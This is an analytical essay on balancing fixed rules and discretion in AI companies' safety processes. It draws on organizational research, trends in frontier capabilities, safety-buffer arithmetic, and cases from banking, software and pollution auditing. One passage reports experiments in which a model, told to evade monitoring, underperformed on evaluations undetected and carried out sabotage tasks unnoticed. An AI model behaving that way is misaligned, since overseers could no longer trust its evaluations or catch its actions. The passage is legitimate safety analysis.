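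Suppose an organization has 60 units of attention, and a fixed action uses one unit while an improvised action uses three. An attempt with three fixed actions and seven improvised ones uses 24 units, so the organization can complete two attempts. If eight actions are fixed and two are improvised, an attempt uses only 14 units, and the organization can complete four. The extra attempts partly make up for the loss of flexibility. An organization with too few rules spends its attention on improvising, makes many mistakes, and runs out of time.

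Davis and colleagues also wrote a simple formula to help explain this result. If x is the amount of structure, they represent efficiency by ln(x), the natural logarithm of x, which rises ever more slowly. They represent flexibility by 1/x, which falls quickly at first and then levels off. Performance is one multiplied by the other:

performance = ln(x) / x

Performance is highest, at 0.37, when x is about 2.7. It is zero at x = 1, and at x = 10 it is still 0.23, more than 60% of the maximum. The researchers chose these functions partly because they reproduce the shape of the simulation's results, so the formula helps interpret those results but is not independent evidence for them.

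An AI company that is unsure how detailed to make its safety process might therefore do better to start with slightly too much structure. But the simulated organization loses only a possible payoff and some attention when it follows a bad rule, whereas a real company that follows a bad safety test may wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is safe. Extra structure is a safer error only if people don't assume that following the rules has controlled the risk.

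### Why unpredictability matters more than speed

The simulation does not support the claim that speed alone calls for looser rules. When opportunities arrived more often, organizations earned more at every level, but the best level of structure stayed the same. Rules kept working because the new opportunities followed the same pattern as the old ones.

Unpredictability makes rules less useful because it removes the pattern they rely on. In the simulation, the fixed actions have the same overall split between 0 and 1 as the environment. With an 80–20 split, a fixed action matches a feature of the environment 68% of the time, because both have the more common value 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and the less common value 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). An improvised action matches 50% of the time. With a 50–50 split, both kinds of action match 50% of the time, so fixed actions are no longer more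 accurate.

Improvising still lets the organization try something different on another attempt, which helps it deal with varied opportunities, but improvising remains slow and prone to mistakes. In unpredictable conditions, the simulated organizations did best with only a little structure, and they performed considerably worse with even slightly more or less than the best amount. Davis and colleagues infer that managers in such conditions would have to keep watching for drift toward too much or too little structure.

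The formula can also include unpredictability, u:

performance = ln(ux) / ux

The best amount of structure is now about 2.7 divided by unpredictability (u), so doubling u halves it. Doubling u also halves the range of structure that achieves at least 90% of the best result, from about 1.8 to 4.6 when u = 1 to about 0.9 to 2.3 when u = 2. At u = 2, an organization that stayed at 4.6 would fall to about 66% of the best result, and one that cut its structure to 0.5 would achieve nothing.

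These figures are on an arbitrary scale, so a company can't use them to decide how many rules to write. They do show why "conditions are changing, so use judgment" is poor advice by itself. If new models improve quickly in familiar ways, the simulation gives no reason to loosen the process. If they keep gaining abilities nobody expected, the company should have fewer fixed rules, but it has less room for error in choosing them. It is therefore worth measuring how AI progress compares with the safety process on each of the four dimensions separately.

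Davis and colleagues suggest that organizations in unpredictable markets need simple rules for selecting opportunities and for quickly abandoning those that do poorly. A rule for stopping work on a model has a similar form, and it can remain useful after detailed instructions for testing the model are out of date.

The finding about speed may be the hardest to apply to AI safety. The simulated organization can ignore any opportunity it has no time for, which is why a faster stream only helps it. An AI company can't safely ignore a dangerous capability, even when its evaluators are busy, so it has to deal with each one before release or delay the model. As in the example based on Galbraith's account, more arrivals can create a backlog, which could be a reason to settle familiar cases by rule and save people's attention for the others. Speed could then favor more structure in a safety process,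 even though it favored neither more nor less in the simulation.

### Criticisms of contingency theory

Researchers have also questioned whether matching structure to environment improves performance at all. In 1975, Johannes Pennings compared 40 branch offices of an American brokerage firm. Contingency theory predicts that the offices whose structures best suited their environments would be the most effective, but Pennings found that this fit made little difference. His result doesn't support the theory, though the offices belonged to the same firm and did similar work, so they may have varied too little for the effect to show.

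Claudia Bird Schoonhoven criticized contingency theorists in 1981 for saying that structure should "fit" or be "appropriate" to conditions without specifying how performance would change as structure and uncertainty changed together. Schoonhoven tested more precise versions of the theory using data on operating rooms at 17 hospitals, and found that structure could help performance at one level of uncertainty and harm it at another. This supports the idea that the best structure depends on circumstances, but a study of average effects could easily miss the relationship.

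Researchers don't agree on how to measure structure either. *Examining Organic and Mechanistic Structures* (Kessler, Nixon and Nord, 2017) reviewed the research on Burns and Stalker's two types and found that researchers had measured them inconsistently, which makes the results hard to combine. For example, if one researcher counts written rules and another asks who makes decisions, the first will classify a firm with few rules and a powerful chief executive as organic, and the second will classify it as mechanistic.

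The sociologist Gordon Marshall, in *workers wages*, judged that Burns and Stalker's main findings still seemed robust after more than 25 years of research, but conceded that their book presents its causal argument confusingly. Burns and Stalker explained only near the end that they thought the main influence on how managers behaved was the code of conduct set by the chief executive. On that account, firms don't automatically develop the structure their environment requires. An AI company's leaders might keep an unsuitable process because they prefer it, and describe their preference as a response to rapid change.

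### Profit is not safety

For AI safety, the most serious limitation of this research is how it measures success. Eisenhardt studied sales, profits and the speed of decisions. MacCormack and colleagues used ratings of product quality, and Davis and colleagues added up payoffs. None of them measured whether an organization avoided a catastrophe. Schoonhoven's study came closer because it considered how patients fared after surgery, but surgeons operate often enough for researchers to compare rates of harm, whereas a catastrophe caused by an AI model might happen once or never.

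Suppose a company with a loose process earns 100 from each release, with a 1% chance of an accident that costs the public 50,000. A company with a stricter process earns 80, with a 0.1% chance of the same accident. A study of profits would rank the loose process higher. But subtracting the expected cost to the public leaves a net loss of 400 per release for the loose process and a net gain of 30 for the strict one.

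A study could easily miss the accidents. If each of the 29 projects that MacCormack and colleagues examined had carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, there would have been about a 75% chance that none occurred. Even careful measurements of quality would then have given the researchers no sign of the danger.

The example assumes that stricter rules reduce accidents, and the simulation raises some doubt about that. Davis and colleagues measured mistakes by counting the actions that failed to match in each attempt. In predictable conditions, adding structure reduced the average number of mistakes and eliminated the large ones. They suggest that organizations that must avoid mistakes, such as nuclear power plants, can use very extensive structure in these conditions with little loss of performance. In highly unpredictable conditions, organizations made some very large mistakes at every level of structure,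 including the best one.

If AI development is that unpredictable, a company can't count on detailed rules or expert judgment to prevent every serious error. It would also need ways to keep an error from becoming a disaster, such as wide safety buffers, limited early releases, and the ability to stop quickly. These measures could be worth having even if they reduced profits in every year without an accident.

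## How fast are capabilities changing compared with the safety process?

In the simulation by Davis and colleagues, the best amount of structure stayed the same when change was faster but fell when change was less predictable. Whether an AI company should loosen its safety process therefore depends partly on which kind of change it faces. Frontier AI rates high on velocity, ambiguity and complexity in recent measurements. Unpredictability is harder to rate because overall capability has risen fairly steadily between a few sharp breaks, while particular abilities have arrived with little warning. Applying these four dimensions to AI companies is an inference from research on other organizations.

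The pace of AI progress is informative only when compared with process lag, the time between a capability appearing and the matching safeguard working. A company that can test and protect a model in a month can cope with progress that would be too fast for one that needs a year.

### Longer tasks, faster doubling

METR tracks progress with the time horizon, which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert takes to do it. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on software tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

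When Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR published its latest update on November 20, 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the current doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the earlier rate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

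The pace is better established than any one model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans need for each task. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that is more than four months of progress, enough to matter to a company deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. The choice of tasks affects the estimated pace more. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

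Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

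Benchmarks also differ from ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data on how AI is used inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations, none of which its staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results are less reassuring about cyberattacks than about research, because a computer can often check whether an attack works, and training has brought large gains on tasks that can be checked this way.

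### Where the trends broke

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen faster since late 2024, when companies added reasoning to their models (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on November 9, 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra. That score is higher than even the faster trend predicted, though it is only one data point.

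Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of the four measures it examined, a set of tasks on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Companies also sped up at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025.

Whether Anthropic's acceleration continues depends partly on its cause. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence. If METR is right, better models could keep speeding up the work on their successors. But nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did, in which case the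 pace might settle at its new level.

OpenAI's pretraining loss shows the sharpest acceleration. OpenAI wants companies to use this measure for shared limits. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI techniques merely harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code held out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

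overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. At the old rate, OpenAI would have needed almost seven years to cover that distance. At the new rate, it would need less than one.

The break may partly reflect timing. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released a model around March 2026 that combined two years of research. On this view, OpenAI was catching up, and the decline in loss would slow once it had used up the backlog of research. Mowshowitz also notes that the sample of code was small. He adds that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, though he doubts this explanation himself.

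Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index shows the same break. To explain the difference, METR hypothesized on December 5 that models differ in how well they use additional output, so a better pretrained model may not gain as much as another from writing at greater length, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A company that set its testing schedule by loss would have sped it up sharply in 2026, while one that used either index would not have had the same reason to.

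### What a schedule can handle

If capabilities change quickly but regularly, a company can follow a schedule to manage the change. Suppose a model's score on a dangerous task rises by ten points every quarter, and the company needs a safeguard in place at 100. When the score reaches 60, the company has a year to prepare. If the rate doubles to 20 points a quarter, it has six months, so it must start at a lower score or work faster, but it can keep the same rule and change the numbers.

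But suppose the score stays at 60 for three quarters and jumps to 100 in the fourth. The average is still ten points a quarter, yet tests during the first nine months would not show the jump coming. Testing more often would help the company notice the jump sooner, but would not give it time to build the safeguard beforehand.

METR's time horizons have been closer to the regular case. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of about 15 to 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). If Astra's work week means 40 hours, the horizon has since reached the top of the forecast range. But going from five hours to 40 takes only three doublings,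 or 10.8 months at the recent pace and 21 at the older one, so a forecaster who had trusted the recent trend would have come close.

Particular abilities appear much less regularly. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.70 to 0.68. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in about 4.6 months. The company could use that estimate to schedule a safety review, but it could not tell from the loss alone whether the next unexpected capability would be in mathematics or weapons design.

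Anthropic accepts in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. This uncertainty fits a process that fixes review dates but leaves the contents of each review open.

### Harder to read, with more to check

Stronger models have made the evidence harder to interpret. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because few of its tasks were long enough to challenge the model. In March, METR (2026) found that its results were becoming more sensitive to the method of analysis. Correcting one modeling mistake lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected earlier models less. METR has since added longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,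 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are still getting harder to measure.

Access to confidential information does not necessarily settle how fast capabilities are advancing. Much of what METR saw at Anthropic could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organizations were unsure what it meant. The resulting estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had apparently already crossed it.

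Models may also undermine the tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers told Astra to evade monitoring. The model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting the company's monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra did so more readily in ordinary use, and the model was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions.

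These results also show why the environment is complex. Compared with Sol, Astra was better at cyberattacks, more resistant to jailbreaks and harder to monitor. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The company cannot judge each result separately, because a low flag count is less reassuring if the model has become better at avoiding flags. Anthropic's thresholds also depend on one another. Anthropic warns that automated AI research could make all the other dangers in its policy develop very quickly.

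### How long the safety process takes

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra was available within 11 weeks, by November 18. Competitors also release models between one developer's releases. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* Epoch scores within three points of one another for leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Fable 5.2 overtook them all the next month.

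Some safety work fits into gaps of this length. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after finding that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, and it strengthened its protections first, though it may have begun preparing them earlier. Other work is too slow or infrequent to fit. METR's investigation at Anthropic took a few months, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 four days after METR published the results. Anthropic's Risk Reports appear every three to six months, and a company can release one or two more models between reports.

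Safeguards can take longer still. Anthropic activated its level 3 protections 20 months after it adopted its first policy, though building them may have taken only part of that time. Its automated system for finding jailbreaks gives a closer estimate of how long building a safeguard takes, because Anthropic completed it a little over seven months after announcing the goal.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, create another deadline. Mantell and Stewart found that the best of them matched the cybersecurity performance of the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. A company that needs seven months to protect a dangerous cyber capability may finish just as attackers get a similar one from an open-weight model.

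The mismatch is clearest in Anthropic's laboratory trial of biological risk. Such "wet-lab" trials study practical laboratory work instead of written answers, typically by comparing people who have a model's help with people who do not. Recruiting participants, supervising them and analyzing their work takes much longer than running a set of questions. Anthropic attributed its ambiguous results largely to this delay, since stronger models had appeared in the meantime.

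Suppose a trial takes six months. If the company released a new model every two and a half months, it would release two more before it had the results. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would grow about threefold during the trial.

A slow trial of an older model could still be useful. If the model clearly helped novices, its stronger successors probably would too, so the company should put safeguards on them. A finding that it gave no useful help would provide little evidence about its successors, so the trial can confirm a danger more easily than it can clear the latest model for release. The trial can also show which quick tests best predict success in a real laboratory, and the company can then use those tests on later models.

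### How much time a safety buffer provides

The sixfold safety buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy was meant to cover some of the process lag. If effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, a buffer of size *B* lasts

ln *B* / ln *g* years.

Anthropic's current policy gives a hypothetical example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute rises ninefold. For comparison, Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, though that includes much more than the training of frontier models.

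If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold buffer lasts ln 6 / ln 9 = 0.82 years, or about 9.8 months. If the pace of progress doubles, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year and the buffer lasts 4.9 months. A safeguard that takes six months to build would be ready almost four months before the buffer runs out at the slower pace, but more than a month after it runs out at the faster one.

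Even this assumes that the warning comes as soon as a model enters the buffer, but a model might enter it just after passing a test. Anthropic's next test came after a fourfold rise, which takes 7.6 months at ninefold annual growth and 3.8 months at 81-fold. By then, only a 1.5-fold margin would remain. The company's three-monthly tests would give an earlier warning in both cases.

| | Ninefold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
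|---|---|---|
| A sixfold buffer lasts | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| A fourfold rise takes | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Shortest warning, testing only at fourfold rises | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |
| Shortest warning, testing every three months as well | 6.8 months | 1.9 months |

With both kinds of test, the six-month safeguard would always be ready in time at the slower pace, provided the company analyzed the results within about three weeks. At the faster pace, it could be four months late. A project that took 20 months, as long as the period before Anthropic's level 3 protections, would not be finished in time at either pace, because effective compute would grow 39-fold over those months even at the slower pace. The company would have to start such work long before it got any warning from a test.

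### Stating the buffer in months

A company could instead promise that its tests will give a warning a certain number of months before a model is likely to become dangerous. A lead time of *L* months would require a buffer of *g*^(*L*/12).

Suppose a company needs six months to build a safeguard, allows three months between tests, and takes one month to analyze the results and decide, for a total of ten months. At ninefold annual growth, this requires a 6.2-fold buffer, close to the one Anthropic used. At 81-fold growth, it requires a 39-fold buffer. If the company had committed to a sixfold buffer, that buffer would become inadequate when progress sped up, even if the company followed its policy exactly. Committing to a buffer that lasts ten months would instead require the company to widen it.

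Shortening the process would also work. If the company cut it from ten months to five, a 6.2-fold buffer would again be enough at the faster pace. It might do this by building safeguards before they were needed, or by testing more often. Rushing the analysis would also save time, but could make mistakes more likely.

A buffer stated in months has a weakness because it depends on a forecast. METR's interval for Anthropic's acceleration ran from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. If the same range applied to effective compute, starting from ninefold growth a year, ten months' notice could require a buffer of between 11-fold and 240-fold. A 240-fold buffer might include models the company already sells, which would mean putting the safeguard in place immediately.

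A company that wants to avoid this expense has a reason to forecast slow progress. It could limit its discretion by committing to assume the fastest growth seen in any recent six-month period, unless an outside reviewer accepted a lower figure. But no forecast based on past growth can anticipate a sudden break in the trend. At OpenAI's 2022–2025 rate, a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken 2.7 years, compared with 4.6 months at the rate since February.

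The company also has to choose a measure that rises with the danger. Estimating effective compute from pretraining loss alone would miss gains from reinforcement learning, the drawback Kaplan raised about OpenAI's proposed limits. For cyber risk, performance on realistic attacks would be more relevant, as long as the tests were hard enough to distinguish the newest models.

If a model moves through the buffer faster than expected, the company has less time than the buffer was supposed to provide. It can recover that time only by holding the model back until the safeguard is ready, so a buffer stated in months still needs a rule for when the forecast is wrong.

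## How have fixed and discretionary controls performed in other industries?

When a forecast of AI progress is wrong, someone must decide whether to hold a model back, and that person may have good reasons to want it released. People in other industries face similar decisions. Banks judge how risky their loans are, software firms judge whether an update is ready, and public officials judge whether a factory or a drug is safe enough. Researchers studying these decisions often measure harm, which most studies of computer firms did not.

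German banks understated their risks when regulators let them do the estimating, while pollution inspectors in India achieved more when they chose which factories to visit than when the factories were chosen at random. Unlike the inspectors, the banks gained from lenient judgments. Evidence that inspectors use discretion well over other people's factories therefore doesn't show that firms will use it well over their own products.

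| Setting | Who judges | Who gains from a lenient judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Bank capital in Germany | The bank, about its own loans | The bank |
| Updates to CrowdStrike's security software | The firm, about its own product | The firm, which can release faster |
| Changes to business software | Colleagues or managers outside the team | The team that wrote the change |
| Factory audits in Gujarat, India | An auditor whom the factory chooses and pays | The factory and the auditor |
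| Factory inspections in Gujarat | A public regulator | The factory |
| Drug approval in the United States | A public regulator with a deadline | The drug's maker, and the regulator when time is short |

An AI company that runs its own tests and chooses its own safeguards is in much the same position as the banks. Applying any of these findings to AI companies still requires inference, and the incentives are more comparable than the numbers.

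### Banks that estimated their own risk

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, money from shareholders that absorbs losses when borrowers default. Capital is expensive, so banks usually prefer to hold less. From 2007, German banks could use their own statistical models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A formula then turned these estimates into a capital requirement, so that banks with riskier loans would have to hold more.

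Suppose a bank lends €100 million and the basic capital requirement is 8%, or €8 million. The formula multiplies that requirement by a risk weight. If the bank's model gives a weight of 50%, the bank needs €4 million of capital. A more optimistic model that gives 35% would reduce this to €2.8 million.

Banks moved to the new system in stages, so *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) could compare loans under the two systems. It found that banks systematically underreported risk, and that banks with more to gain underreported it more. An earlier version of the study found that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates, which means 50 to 100 more defaults per 10,000 loans than the models predicted. Loans made under the new system also defaulted more often, even though they had lower risk weights.

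The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and left it out of the modelled figures they gave regulators, rather than underestimating it by mistake. Outsiders could check an AI company in a similar way by comparing what it tells safety reviewers about a model's abilities with what it tells customers and investors.

The German rules fixed the formula and the basic requirement, but banks could get around them because the banks themselves supplied the most important number. A precise capability threshold has the same weakness if the company that wants to release a model also estimates whether the model has crossed it. The study therefore supports fixed gates only where someone other than the company measures the model, or where the company has little room to adjust the result.

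It may be harder to catch an AI company underestimating its risks than a bank. Banks make thousands of loans, and within a few years researchers can compare the banks' predictions with the actual defaults. If an AI company puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, nobody may ever be able to check. But some people at AI companies took their jobs because they worry about these risks, and Anthropic has published findings that reflected badly on its own safeguards.

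Letting officials make the judgment would not remove every conflict of interest. *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025) observes that national regulators also have to consider whether their own country's banks can compete. A government that wants its AI companies to stay ahead would have a similar reason to be lenient.

### A simple floor under a complicated rule

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, thought complicated rules would cause trouble even if everyone reported honestly. He made the argument in *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), a speech he wrote with the economist Vasileios Madouros. A dog can catch a Frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that it sees the disc at a roughly constant angle. Haldane thought regulators should look for similarly simple rules.

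He distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. Regulators can fine-tune a policy to every detail under risk, but simple rules work better under uncertainty because they are "more robust to ignorance." Complicated rules require estimating many numbers, and financial crises are too rare to provide much data. An analyst who can adjust 20 weights to explain 20 past bank failures may fit all of them perfectly and still be unable to predict the next one.

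According to the Bank of England (2012), Haldane found that simple measures did better than more complex risk-weighted ones at predicting bank failures. One such measure was the leverage ratio, which divides a bank's capital by its total assets without weighting them for risk. AI companies have even less data on catastrophes than bank regulators do, which gives them a reason to prefer a simple trigger to an elaborate scoring system. But while Haldane could check his measures against banks that had failed, nobody can yet check which simple measure of an AI model best predicts a disaster, and a rule based on the wrong measure offers little protection.

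Simple rules also create their own incentives. If a bank needs the same capital for a safe government bond as for a speculative loan, it has a reason to choose the loan, which pays more. Similarly, Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push AI companies toward more reinforcement learning.

The Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* (2012) records how other officials responded to the speech. Erkki Liikanen, the governor of Finland's central bank, asked whether Haldane wanted simple measures to replace risk-weighted ones or to complement them. Liikanen said that using both would no longer be simple but could make sense.

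In the earlier example, suppose regulators also require capital of at least 3% of total lending, or €3 million. The bank could still use an optimistic model to lower its requirement from €4 million, but not below €3 million. An AI company could create a similar floor by giving every new frontier model a minimum level of security and misuse filtering, regardless of test results. The company could then use its judgment to add safeguards, but not to remove the basic ones.

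An interviewer at the Atlanta Fed's *2013 Financial Markets Conference* (2013) summed up Haldane's ideal as "some simple rules with a fair amount of regulatory discretion." This resembles the third position, a few fixed rules with judgment inside them, except that the regulator, rather than the bank, would exercise the judgment.

### A fast track around the safety checks

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, had more careful procedures for one kind of update than for another. Its Falcon sensor runs on customers' computers and monitors them for attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*, engineers run automated tests on each new version of the sensor and install it on the company's own machines. Early adopters get it next, and then everyone else. Customers can also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

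The company also sent out Rapid Response Content, small files that tell the sensor what suspicious behavior to look for. It updated these files often because attackers keep changing their methods. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* notes that they did not go through the same internal tests and reviews as software updates. An automated program checked them, but the company did not release them in stages.

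On July 19, 2024, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file required the sensor to check 21 inputs, but the sensor received only 20, so it tried to read memory it should not have touched. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the computers that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online.

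If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of its customers' computers and waited two hours, the same mistake might have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. Unlike a longer list of tests, a staged release could have limited the damage without anyone having to predict the mismatch. In its *PIR Executive Summary* (2024), CrowdStrike promised to release content in stages, starting with a small group of systems.

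This case supports a fixed order of release, with judgment about what goes into each update. It also shows how an exemption can undermine a good rule. CrowdStrike had a reasonable motive for moving faster, since customers needed protection against new attacks, but the files it sent most often had the weakest controls.

AI companies also change their systems between major releases, for example by connecting a model to new tools, retraining a filter or exempting certain customers. Anthropic's eleven-month lapse in filtering contractors' chats did not depend on a new model. If a safety policy applies only to new models, the company may make many risky changes without review.

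Staged release is less useful when harm takes longer to appear. CrowdStrike's customers noticed within minutes that their computers had crashed, but an AI company might not learn for months that someone had used its model to work on a weapon. A single user in the first 1% could also cause a catastrophe. A small first release can expose common, visible faults, but the company still has to look for rare and hidden ones beforehand.

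### Approval by people outside the team

If a firm can't be trusted to exempt its own updates, having someone else approve every change might seem safer. Many companies do this with their business software, requiring a team to get approval from a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee that reviews proposed changes) before altering a program.

DORA, a research program that surveys software professionals, has studied whether outside approval of software changes helps. In *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim report that organizations with outside approval took longer to deliver changes, released them less often and needed more time to recover from failures. Outside approval was not correlated with the share of changes that failed. They concluded that it was worse than having no approval process.

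Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* adds that organizations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because DORA's performance measures include speed. A committee that makes people wait will lower an organization's score even if it prevents some accidents. The surveys found no benefit for the failure rate, which is more relevant to safety.

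One plausible explanation is that a distant committee doesn't understand the changes well enough to spot mistakes. Committee approval may also make them harder to find. If the committee meets once a week and approves 20 changes for release together, engineers have 20 changes to check when something breaks, rather than the one they would usually have if each change were released separately.

Many regulations require a software change to be approved by someone other than the programmer who wrote it. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* says a colleague on the same team can do this, and automated tests can catch many problems before release. This keeps a second person's approval as a fixed requirement but leaves the judgment to people who know the code.

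These surveys show correlations in self-reported data. Firms with fragile systems may have set up committees because they were already having trouble. The committees could then have prevented some failures even if these firms looked no better than others. The surveys also mostly cover ordinary failures that engineers can reverse, whereas a company can't take back a model's weights once others have downloaded them.

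The DORA findings suggest that judgment by well-informed people works better than formal approval by poorly informed ones. An AI company should therefore be wary of a safety committee that sees only a short summary on the day of release. The findings have little bearing on METR's reviews of Anthropic, in which specialists spent weeks or months with confidential evidence.

### Auditors whom the factories paid

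Even a knowledgeable outside reviewer can be unreliable if it depends on the company it reviews for business. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. The rules included safeguards: the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, an audit firm could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

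Regulators, auditors and factories agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, usually less than it cost to take the measurements properly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that 29% of these audits falsely reported a pollution reading as below the legal limit. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit.

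The researchers conducted a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half kept the existing system, and for the rest the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

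Auditors in the new system reported pollution levels 50% to 70% higher than auditors in the old one did, and they falsely reported compliance about 80% less often. Some audit firms worked for factories in both groups at the same time, and they also reported more truthfully under the new system. This suggests that the incentives mattered more than the honesty of particular auditors. The factories, especially the dirtiest ones, also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

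The comparison shows that a precise limit can fail when the people who measure a firm depend on that firm. It does not test rules against judgment, because both groups faced the same legal limits. Supporters of fixed gates for AI would need independent tests as well as clear thresholds.

Unlike the old auditors in Gujarat, Anthropic's outside reviewers may have no financial interest in the company they review. But Anthropic chooses many of them and controls what they can see. If AI evaluation becomes a business in which companies shop for reviewers, the problems in Gujarat could become more relevant. A second evaluator could then repeat a random sample of the tests, though repeating a long laboratory trial would cost far more than taking another pollution reading.

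The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. An AI company or regulator that copied only the cheapest change might not get the same result.

### Inspectors who chose where to look

The same researchers also studied Gujarat's public inspectors, who had much more freedom than the private auditors. The state's Pollution Control Board regulated about 20,000 factories and chose which ones to visit. That discretion might help inspectors find the worst polluters or let them overlook their friends' factories.

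*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on 960 factories, divided into two equal groups. The researchers doubled the inspection rate in one group and chose the extra visits at random. To keep the comparison fair, the officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a factory belonged to.

The extra inspections improved compliance only slightly. The researchers attribute this to poor targeting, because random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose themselves. Inspectors using their own judgment visited half the factories less than once a year but might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times.

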